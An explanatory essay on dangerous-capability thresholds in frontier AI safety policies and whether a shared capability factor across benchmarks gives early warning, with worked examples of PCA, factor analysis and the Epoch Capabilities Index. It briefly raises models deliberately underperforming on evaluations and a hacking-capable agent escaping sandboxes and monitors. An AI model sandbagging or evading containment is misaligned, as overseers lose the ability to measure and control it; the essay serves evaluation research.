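# Do correlated AI capabilities make dangerous thresholds arrive together or give early warning?

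## The question and the terms it needs

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's own policy, or a regulator's, calls for stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing the work of AI researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of those policies set such thresholds. As Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced a new version of its policy, if a model can do the dangerous thing, stricter safeguards should follow, for instance against misuse or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

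Safeguards take time to build and to test against simulated attacks. A developer that first discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model must either hold the model back while it builds safeguards or release it without them, and even a model that is held back can do harm if someone steals it. Developers therefore want early warning. Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and whether developers get that warning depends partly on this correlation. It could help them, because results on easy tests would then carry information about dangerous abilities. It could also mean that biology, hacking and automated research all become dangerous in the same model, with none of them arriving earlier as a warning.

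### What the thresholds require

For biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold called High, which a model reaches when it gives people with only a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must let them do more than they could have done with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not qualify.

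For cyberattacks, the framework also has a threshold called Critical, which is higher than High. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's model Astra has reached this threshold, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

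Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that is met in either of two cases. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progresses as much in one year as it would have in two at the old pace, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

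This wording can change, and some of the safeguards attached to it are more binding than others. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting its framework. Anthropic presents its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone.

The timing of required safeguards matters more for early warning. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. A test just before launch is therefore early enough for the High level but too late for the Critical level, where the warning has to come from an earlier model or an early checkpoint of the same model.

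### Why developers seldom test the danger itself

The most direct test of a biological threshold would have novices attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous laboratory work, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Even this test can't include the harmful steps themselves, for legal and safety reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such exercises threat simulations in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The report describes them as "extremely resource intensive" and probably not feasible for every model.

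Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and still found the evidence ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The models also passed most of the company's quick tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that risk was low, but passing them was too weak as evidence to show that risk was high.

A direct measurement of automated research can come after the fact. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches the Critical level when it produces a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The acceleration has therefore been under way for months by the time anyone has measured it, and OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator in its framework.

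Developers therefore infer dangerous capabilities from benign proxies, which are ordinary measures such as science or coding benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tests of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving because scores on them correlate with performance in specialised fields. Automated comparisons of this kind take days. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment.

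A precursor test measures an ability that experts think a model must have before the dangerous capability can appear. If novices can't make a pathogen because they lack laboratory skill, a test of whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work is a precursor test. It can mislead because the experts may have picked the wrong obstacle, or because ability on paper may not carry over to laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial of 153 people in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work.

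Both kinds of substitute work as alarms, and an alarm's usefulness depends on its lead time, the interval between the alarm and the moment the threshold is crossed. Google DeepMind (2024) built its first policy around this idea, promising to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The current version sets alert thresholds below the critical ones, leaving a safety buffer between them. The buffer has to cover the wait until the next test and the time needed to put safeguards in place.

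### Ability, the shared factor and the threshold

Correlation here is between the columns of a benchmark matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Two benchmarks correlate strongly when models that score above average on one also score above average on the other, by roughly proportional margins. A correlation of 1 means that either score determines the other exactly, and 0 means that neither score helps predict the other with a straight line.

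If almost all the columns correlate, one number per model can account for much of the table. That number is the shared factor, written *g*. It summarises how models differ and need not correspond to any single mechanism inside them. A model's ability in domain *k* (biology, say) is then

$$a_k = \lambda_k \, g + s_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the loading, the amount by which the ability rises when *g* rises by one unit, and $s_k$ is the specific part, which is whatever remains of the model's ability in that domain once the shared factor is taken out. A model trained mainly on biological sequence data might have a low *g* and a large specific part in biology. Each domain also has a threshold $c_k$, and a model crosses it when $a_k$ reaches $c_k$.

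So a domain can become dangerous early because its threshold is low, because its loading is high, or because developers have put special effort into it. CSIS argues that danger rises unevenly, because cyber operations take place entirely online and training favours skills that a computer can check, such as coding, whereas a pathogen still requires materials and a laboratory. The points about cyber concern its loading and its specific part, and the point about pathogens concerns the height of the threshold $c_k$ for biology.

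Each threshold $c_k$ depends partly on who is using the model and how the threshold is worded. CSIS compares a threshold to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder that AI can lengthen. A state laboratory already has most of the resources it needs, so the model has less to add, and $c_k$ is lower for that laboratory than for a novice. OpenAI defines its High level for AI research as the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant, a much lower bar than replacing the whole staff. It chose that bar deliberately so that its safety and security work would be well advanced before the Critical level, which means that part of the distance between thresholds comes from how developers define them.

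### How correlation could help, and how it could hurt

If the loadings are high and the specific parts small, a developer could learn a good deal about a domain it had not tested. This is most valuable where testing is nearly impossible. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but a company without access to one could still reason from a model's general level. Correlation also helps check the tests themselves, because it makes a single low score stand out. If a model does well everywhere except on the hacking evaluation, the evaluation may be faulty, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, a possibility the Frontier Model Forum raises for unexpectedly low scores.

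The Forum does not consider the inference safe in all cases. Two models can get similar scores on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow and dangerous field. The method also gets weaker close to a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may reflect a meaningful step towards the danger.

The same equation supports the pessimistic case. If one number, *g*, drives every ability, a single release can carry several abilities over their thresholds, and the developer has to produce safeguards against biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control at the same time. The dangers may also make each other worse. According to OpenAI's framework, a model that can hack and can act for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitors that contain every other risk. Anthropic observes that automated research alone could speed up AI progress until all the other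 threats on its list develop very quickly. Crossing the automated research threshold would make *g* itself grow faster.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that precursor tests assume a sufficient gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous ability. They describe three possible outcomes. The precursor may appear well before the dangerous ability, so the test gives early warning. The gap may be smaller than expected, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. Or the dangerous ability may arrive with no earlier precursor, which could happen if a third factor produced both abilities at once. A shared factor is an obvious candidate, but it would have this effect only if both abilities crossed their thresholds at about the same level of *g*.

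Several alarms may also fail together, because all of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart report that on one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. With better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If evaluators use the same weak scaffolding in every domain, five reassuring results may provide little more evidence than one. This is a correlation between the tests' errors, and it could be high even if the abilities had nothing in common. Strong correlation between abilities makes the shared error harder to notice, because scores that all understate ability still agree with each other.

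### Strength, distance and pace

The hopeful and pessimistic cases both assume that AI capabilities are correlated. They differ on the distance between thresholds and on how *g* grows, neither of which a correlation coefficient measures. The strength of the correlation determines how well one ability predicts another. The distance between thresholds determines how much *g* must grow between the alarm and the danger. The pace of growth and the size of its steps determine how many months that takes and how many models someone could test along the way.

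In a hypothetical example, two abilities each have a loading of 1 on *g*. The alarm is troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and the danger is guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. Among existing models, *g* has a standard deviation of 3. Each ability's specific part has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of everything else. The correlation between the two abilities is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. A new leading model appears every six months, with *g* one unit higher than the last.

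In the first world, the alarm sounds at an ability of 10 and the danger begins at 16, typically six releases, or three years, later. The difference between the two specific parts has a standard deviation of about 1.4 units, which lengthens or shortens that gap by eight or nine months and still leaves ample time.

In the second world, the alarm is set at 10 and the danger begins at 10.5. The gap is three months of growth, but new models are released only every six months. So even if the specific parts were zero, a single model would cross both thresholds about half the time. When the specific parts aren't zero, the danger will sometimes come before the alarm.

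The correlation is 0.9 in both worlds because it describes how models differ from one another, and moving a threshold doesn't change their scores. The correlation also wouldn't show a change in the pace of progress. If a new training method raised *g* by seven units in a single release, the first world could lose its three years of warning even if every threshold stayed the same. Google's policy allows more frequent tests or lower alert thresholds if progress speeds up, but more frequent testing helps only if there is a model, or a checkpoint of one, in the gap.

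Weaker correlation would not always help. Larger specific parts would make the comfortable interval in the first world less dependable. In the second world, the two dates would be further apart, so the alarm would sometimes give useful warning and sometimes come well after the danger.

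## How a shared factor is extracted from benchmark scores

Evaluators can't observe $g$, a loading or a specific part directly, so they have to estimate them from the scores in a benchmark matrix. They mostly use one of three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores along which models differ most. Factor analysis estimates what the benchmarks share separately from what belongs to each one alone. Item response models treat each score as a point on an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. The methods make different assumptions and can give different percentages for the same matrix.

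### From a table to one number

Suppose four models have taken three benchmarks, with these invented percentage scores:

| Model | Science | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 30 | 17 |
| B | 52 | 26 | 47 |
| C | 48 | 42 | 65 |
| D | 64 | 62 | 71 |

The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every column an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The averages here are 50, 40 and 50, and the standard deviations are 10, 14 and 21, so Model A's scores become −1.40, −0.71 and −1.57. Without this step, maths would dominate the result just because its scores are the most spread out.

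The correlation between two benchmarks is the average, across the four models, of the product of each model's standardised scores on them. It is 0.74 for science and coding, 0.86 for science and maths, and 0.73 for coding and maths.

PCA then finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up all the weights would always increase the variation. The best weights here are 0.588 for science, 0.557 for coding and 0.586 for maths. Coding has a slightly lower weight because it correlates less with the other two. The resulting weighted sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

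Finally, the analyst projects each model onto the first component, which just means applying the weights to its standardised scores. For model A this gives

$$0.588 \times (-1.40) + 0.557 \times (-0.71) + 0.586 \times (-1.57) = -2.14$$

The estimates of $g$ are −0.52 for model B, 0.38 for C and 2.29 for D. B beat C in science, but C has the higher estimate because it did better in coding and maths.

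The variance of those four numbers is 2.56. The three standardised columns have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 85% of it. The lowest possible share is a third, which is what the first component would account for if the three benchmarks were completely unrelated, since each contributes a variance of 1.

### Separating the shared part from the rest

PCA summarises all the variation in the table, whatever its source. Factor analysis applies the equation $a_k = \lambda_k g + s_k$ to standardised scores and assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to each other. Under that assumption, two benchmarks correlate only because both depend on $g$, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

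For the invented table, this is enough to solve for the loadings by hand. The squared loading for science is

$$\lambda_{\text{sci}}^2 = \frac{0.743 \times 0.857}{0.735} = 0.87$$

where the top line holds the two correlations that involve science and the bottom line the one that doesn't. The loadings come out at 0.93 for science, 0.80 for coding and 0.92 for maths. A squared loading is the fraction of a benchmark's variance that $g$ accounts for, and the average of the three is 78%. PCA gave 85% for the same table because its first component also absorbs some of the variance that belongs to single benchmarks.

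The shared factor leaves 36% of the variance in coding scores unexplained. Some of that may be real coding skill beyond a model's general level, and some may be noise from ambiguous questions or a badly chosen prompt. With one score per benchmark, factor analysis can't separate the two. This matters for early warning because a real specific skill can help a model reach a threshold, but noise can't.

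Three benchmarks are too few to test whether one factor is enough. They have three correlations between them and one loading each, so the three loadings reproduce the correlations exactly. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations but only ten loadings. The loadings won't reproduce all of the correlations exactly, and a large mismatch is evidence for a second factor.

### Scores as points on a curve

Both methods assume straight-line relationships, which test scores don't follow near 0% and 100%. Suppose a single ability determines every score, and four models of steadily increasing ability get 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% on an easy benchmark. On a much harder one they get 0%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.54, because scores on the easy benchmark level off at about the point where scores on the hard one start to rise. PCA would find a sizeable second component in these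 scores even though there is no second ability.

Item response models deal with this by building the curve in. They come from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

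$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point, so its role is similar to that of a loading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

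The equation can also be used to compare two models that never took the same test, through a third model that took both tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 40 points harder. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 40 points more capable than the old one.

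An unrepresentative score at one link in the chain distorts the estimates that depend on it. If the developer of the third model had trained it specially for the hard benchmark, so that it scored 50% there too, that benchmark would look 20 points easier and the new model 20 points weaker. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so many overlapping results support each link. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

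The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty and slope of one old benchmark, WinoGrande. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. Such a scale is much like degrees Celsius, in that differences are meaningful but ratios are not. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes this comparison for abilities of this kind.

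Epoch originally fitted the equation by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Its current method is Bayesian and gives each model a range of plausible values, reported as an average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because everything else is measured relative to them. A model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark can still distinguish between models.

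The equation assumes that one number is enough, so none of this tests that assumption. If $C_m$ is higher for one model than for another, the equation predicts a higher score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues say this isn't literally true, and they looked at where it fails. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude models tended to do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Gemini models did better. These gaps are noisy estimates of the specific parts.

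A single scale is least informative about specialised models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This could happen with a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### How many factors to keep

PCA on ten benchmarks always produces ten components, and most of them are noise. Parallel analysis is a standard way to decide how many to keep. The analyst generates many random tables with the same numbers of models and benchmarks but no real relationships, for example by shuffling each benchmark's scores separately, then runs PCA on each table and records the size of every component. The analyst keeps the first real component if it is larger than the first component in, for example, 95% of the random tables. The second real component is compared with the random second components in the same way, and so on until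 a component fails the test.

Random tables are the right comparison because chance produces correlations, especially in small samples. With four models and normally distributed scores, two unrelated benchmarks are equally likely to show any correlation between −1 and 1. Their correlation would exceed 0.73, the lowest in the invented table, about 13% of the time. The first component of a random table that small accounts for more than half the variance on average, so the invented table's 85% is weak evidence of a shared factor. With 156 models and ten benchmarks, the first component of a random table has a variance of only about 1.5 out of 10, or 15%.

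Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is very strong, because the total variance is fixed at the number of benchmarks. With ten benchmarks, if the first component accounts for 7.7 of the 10 units of variance, only 2.3 remain for the other nine. The second component would need more than half of that to exceed the second component from random data, which is typically about 1.3. Some versions of the test adjust for this by comparing only the variance that the benchmarks share. In the ordinary version, a result of "one factor" means that no second factor is large, but there may be small ones.

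### What the analyses found

Early evidence pointed to several factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, from the original GPT-3 family to systems released in early 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a Stanford test suite. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using the Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity, they settled on three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance.

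That result is still partly consistent with a shared factor, because the three factors were positively correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51. The average correlation across the 27 tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least 57% of the variance. The sample of 29 models was very small for estimating 351 correlations, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the fit was somewhat poor. But a second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also sorted the tasks into reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

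Other researchers were finding a single factor at about the same time. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) report in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that Ilić found one factor that explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards. Ilić and Gignac (2024) then asked, in the title of a paper in the psychology journal *Intelligence*, whether interrelated capabilities in language models indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement". In psychology, achievement means what someone has learned, rather than a general ability to learn or reason. A correlation matrix can't distinguish the two, since broad training and broad ability would both make scores rise together.

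Ruan and colleagues used PCA on a larger and more uniform sample. They collected 77 open base models (trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions) from 21 families and scored them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third was mainly programming. They then used these components to forecast performance on harder tasks.

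So about 17% of the variance lay along two further directions, both involving programming. This is somewhat relevant to cyber risk, because a model's general level would miss part of its programming ability. It is only a hint, since the programming benchmark asked models to write short functions, not to hack.

A more recent sample gave a similar result for models tuned to follow instructions and reason. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which they estimated by principal axis factoring. This method works much like PCA but first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of each benchmark's shared variance. The factor accounted for 75%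 of the total variance.

The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks on a command line, had a loading of 0.83. Squaring that gives about 0.7, so about 30% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores was either specific to that benchmark or noise. Terminal-Bench is probably the closest of the ten benchmarks to the practical skills a hacking agent needs.

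Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of tests adapted from human neuropsychology. Overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. Scores on one test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the low one illustrates that a "general" factor covers only the kinds of test used to derive it.

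### One factor against richer structures

PCA and the factor analyses above are exploratory, meaning that the analyst infers a structure from the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead specified six possible structures in advance and tested how well each fit the data. They used models' answers to individual questions, whereas the earlier studies used benchmark totals. Their data covered more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, up to March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. Because the benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions in total, the researchers repeatedly drew random sets of questions and combined the results.

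Researchers can use individual answers to separate specific skill from some of the noise. If models that do better than $g$ predicts on one mathematics question also do so on others, those questions measure something in common beyond $g$. The bifactor structure therefore lets each answer depend on both $g$ and a separate factor for its benchmark, which is close to the equation $a_k = \lambda_k g + s_k$.

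The bifactor structure predicted held-out answers better than a single factor did, giving a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90%. It also reproduced the correlations between questions somewhat more closely. A more flexible version, which let the benchmark factors correlate, matched those correlations best but reached only 77% on held-out answers, which suggests that it had fitted noise. A structure with six unrelated abilities and no $g$ also reached 95%, but it reproduced the correlations worst, because it treats different benchmarks as having nothing in common.

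Hardy and colleagues conclude that a strong general factor, $g$, is real and that the benchmark factors are largely what remains after accounting for it. The benchmark factors were hard to measure reliably. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable, the typical reliability was 0.85 for $g$, 0.68 for the instruction-following factor and 0.62 for mathematics, but below 0.3 for the other four. Even the bifactor structure missed the usual standards on some measures of fit. When the researchers shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so part of what looks like specific skill may come from features shared across benchmarks, such as question format.

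The method used to extract $g$ matters most at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with a ranking by $g$, after adjusting for model size, type of tuning and who had submitted each model. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Why the percentages don't line up

The figures 82%, 80% and 75% measure different things, so they don't show a decline over time. Burnell and colleagues' 82% is for three factors together, and the comparable figure from Ruan and colleagues is 97%. The 80% comes from PCA and the 75% from factor analysis, which leaves out variance that belongs to single benchmarks. If the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues published are right and one factor explains all the correlations among their benchmarks, PCA on their table would have given about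 77%, so the choice of method makes little difference there. The gap between methods was larger in the invented table because it had only three benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks has more influence. Three coding tests in a table of eight would pull the first component towards coding and make it look stronger, because their scores would agree with one another. Ho and colleagues note that their own method has a similar problem, since splitting one benchmark in half would double its weight without adding information. None of these studies tested whether models can help with biological weapons or attack real computer systems. A figure of 75% or 80% is therefore not direct evidence of a dangerous capability's loading, which could be higher or lower than that of any benchmark in the table.

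The choice of models can change the percentage even when the benchmarks and the method stay the same. In the earlier example of the two worlds, $g$ had a standard deviation of 3 across models and accounted for 9/10 of the variance in each ability. If the models were closer in strength and $g$ had a standard deviation of 1, it would account for only half, even though the abilities depend on $g$ in the same way. Ruan and colleagues deliberately included small and large versions of the same models, which should by itself raise their percentage.

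## How much of the correlation comes from time, scale and small samples

Most tables of benchmark scores mix models from several years, and over those years scores rose on almost every benchmark. Two unrelated skills will correlate strongly in such a table if developers improved both. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but a teacher couldn't use shoe size to pick out the best readers in a class of ten-year-olds. An evaluator who already knows when a new model came out needs to know how much a high science score improves predictions of the model's other skills.

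### Correlation at a fixed date

An analyst can take time out of a correlation by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. Each model then has a residual on each benchmark, which is how far it scored above or below what was typical for its date. The correlation between two sets of residuals is a partial correlation, and three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. For scores $x$ and $y$ and release date $t$,

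$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{xt}\,r_{yt}$ is the correlation the two scores would have if release date were the only thing connecting them. The denominator corrects for each score varying less once the time trend is removed.

Suppose two scores correlate at 0.9 with each other, and each also correlates at 0.9 with release date. Then

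$$\frac{0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.19} \approx 0.47$$

This is the same-date correlation, the correlation between two abilities among models released at about the same time, and it is the one that matters for early warning. In this example, knowing only the release date reduces the typical error in predicting a dangerous ability by 56%, and knowing both the date and the benign proxy's score reduces it by 62%. An evaluator who saw only the pooled correlation of 0.9 would credit the proxy with information that was mostly available from the release date.

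Small changes in the pooled correlation between the two scores also produce large changes in the same-date correlation. A pooled correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.9 would lower the same-date correlation to 0.21, and one of 0.95 would raise it to 0.74.

Adjusting for release date can remove too much. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that later models come with newer data, algorithms and training methods, so the part of a score that rises with release date includes real progress. If the shared factor $g$ grows steadily and drives both abilities, adjusting for date also removes much of its effect. A low same-date correlation therefore means that an evaluator who knows the release date learns little more about one ability by measuring the other, though the two may still be related.

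Release dates give reasonable warning of a dangerous ability while progress stays on trend. They fail when one developer jumps ahead of the trend, as in the earlier example of a training method that raised $g$ by seven units in a single release. A benign proxy could still give warning then, but only if it correlates with the dangerous ability among models released at the same time.

### The correlations that researchers have measured

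Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and so aren't distorted when scores level off near 100%. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. It treats the small gap as a sign that a common factor affects performance on all of them. Epoch's capability index, the ECI, has a median correlation of 0.90 with these benchmarks, but a high correlation is expected because the index is calculated from their scores.

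These are pooled correlations, and Epoch AI warns that they depend heavily on the range of dates. Results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would come out in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

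Benchmarks correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, but this gap probably understates how much the category matters. If, for illustration, every benchmark correlates at 0.75 with release date, then controlling for date lowers the within-category correlation to 0.52 and the cross-category correlation to 0.27, about half as large. The cross-category correlation is the relevant one for early warning, because a benign proxy and the dangerous ability it stands for will usually belong to different categories.

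Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the time trend from the real scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After the adjustment, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer gives the average correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but that figure appears to come from a wider set of eight benchmarks. The 90% share implies an average correlation of about 0.87 for these five.

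So most of the correlation survived, and the worked example's drop from 0.9 to 0.47 is larger than in the typical case, though not in every case. After the adjustment, school arithmetic still correlated at 0.90 with programming, but at only 0.47 with graduate-level science.

Zhu repeated the exercise on much newer models, using a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries. The average rank correlation was 0.79. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, and adjusting for release date lowered this share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large. With one entry per model, the share fell 24.1 points from 90.2%.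 Parallel analysis still found one factor after the adjustment.

In the same paper, Zhu also ran a test closer to the evaluator's problem, trying to predict scores on four benchmarks that resemble paid professional work. Release timing and model size accounted for 46% of the variance in models left out of the fitting, while the average of a model's other eleven scores accounted for 77%. The other scores therefore contained a good deal of information that timing and size didn't. But some of those eleven benchmarks are closely related to the target. When the target was one version of Terminal-Bench, for example, the predictors included a harder version. Zhu notes that a stricter test would hold back all four professional benchmarks at once.

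### One ability, or many improving together

A correlation that remains after the adjustment still needs an explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one with a component analysis of the scores behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. The first component captured about half the variance, much less than in the other analyses, probably because the tests are more varied. They include watching videos, using a computer desktop and playing the factory-building game Factorio. The first component's weights were all positive and fairly even, so it seems to reflect general capability.

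The second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as office work and operating a desktop, and negative weights to video, visual reasoning and the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding and the earlier finding by Ho and colleagues that Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of interpreting images. Many model-benchmark pairs had no score, and Epoch filled the gaps using the five most similar models. This could exaggerate patterns that similar models share, including this one.

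Epoch offers two explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for the large first component. In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities, so the first component mostly reflects how much effort went into a model.

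Some AI systems have had a single narrow skill, while others have had a broad range of skills. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models that had learned only to predict web text overtook specialised systems at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores barely distinguish the two, for the same reason they couldn't settle Ilić and Gignac's question about ability and achievement. Controlling for release date doesn't settle it either. A developer with more money and staff can work on more skills at once, so its models will beat others released at the same time on many benchmarks even if the skills have nothing in common. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in developers'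 heavy spending on training data for particular industries. But developers might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

Growth rates could be another way to tell, since separately trained skills needn't improve at the same speed, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* can't show whether one field improved faster than another. This is because it gives models separate scores for fields such as mathematics, then scales every domain to the level of the general index. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model at 160 on the general scale.

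Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no developer has trained for it, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. If they do, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they struggle to tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice.

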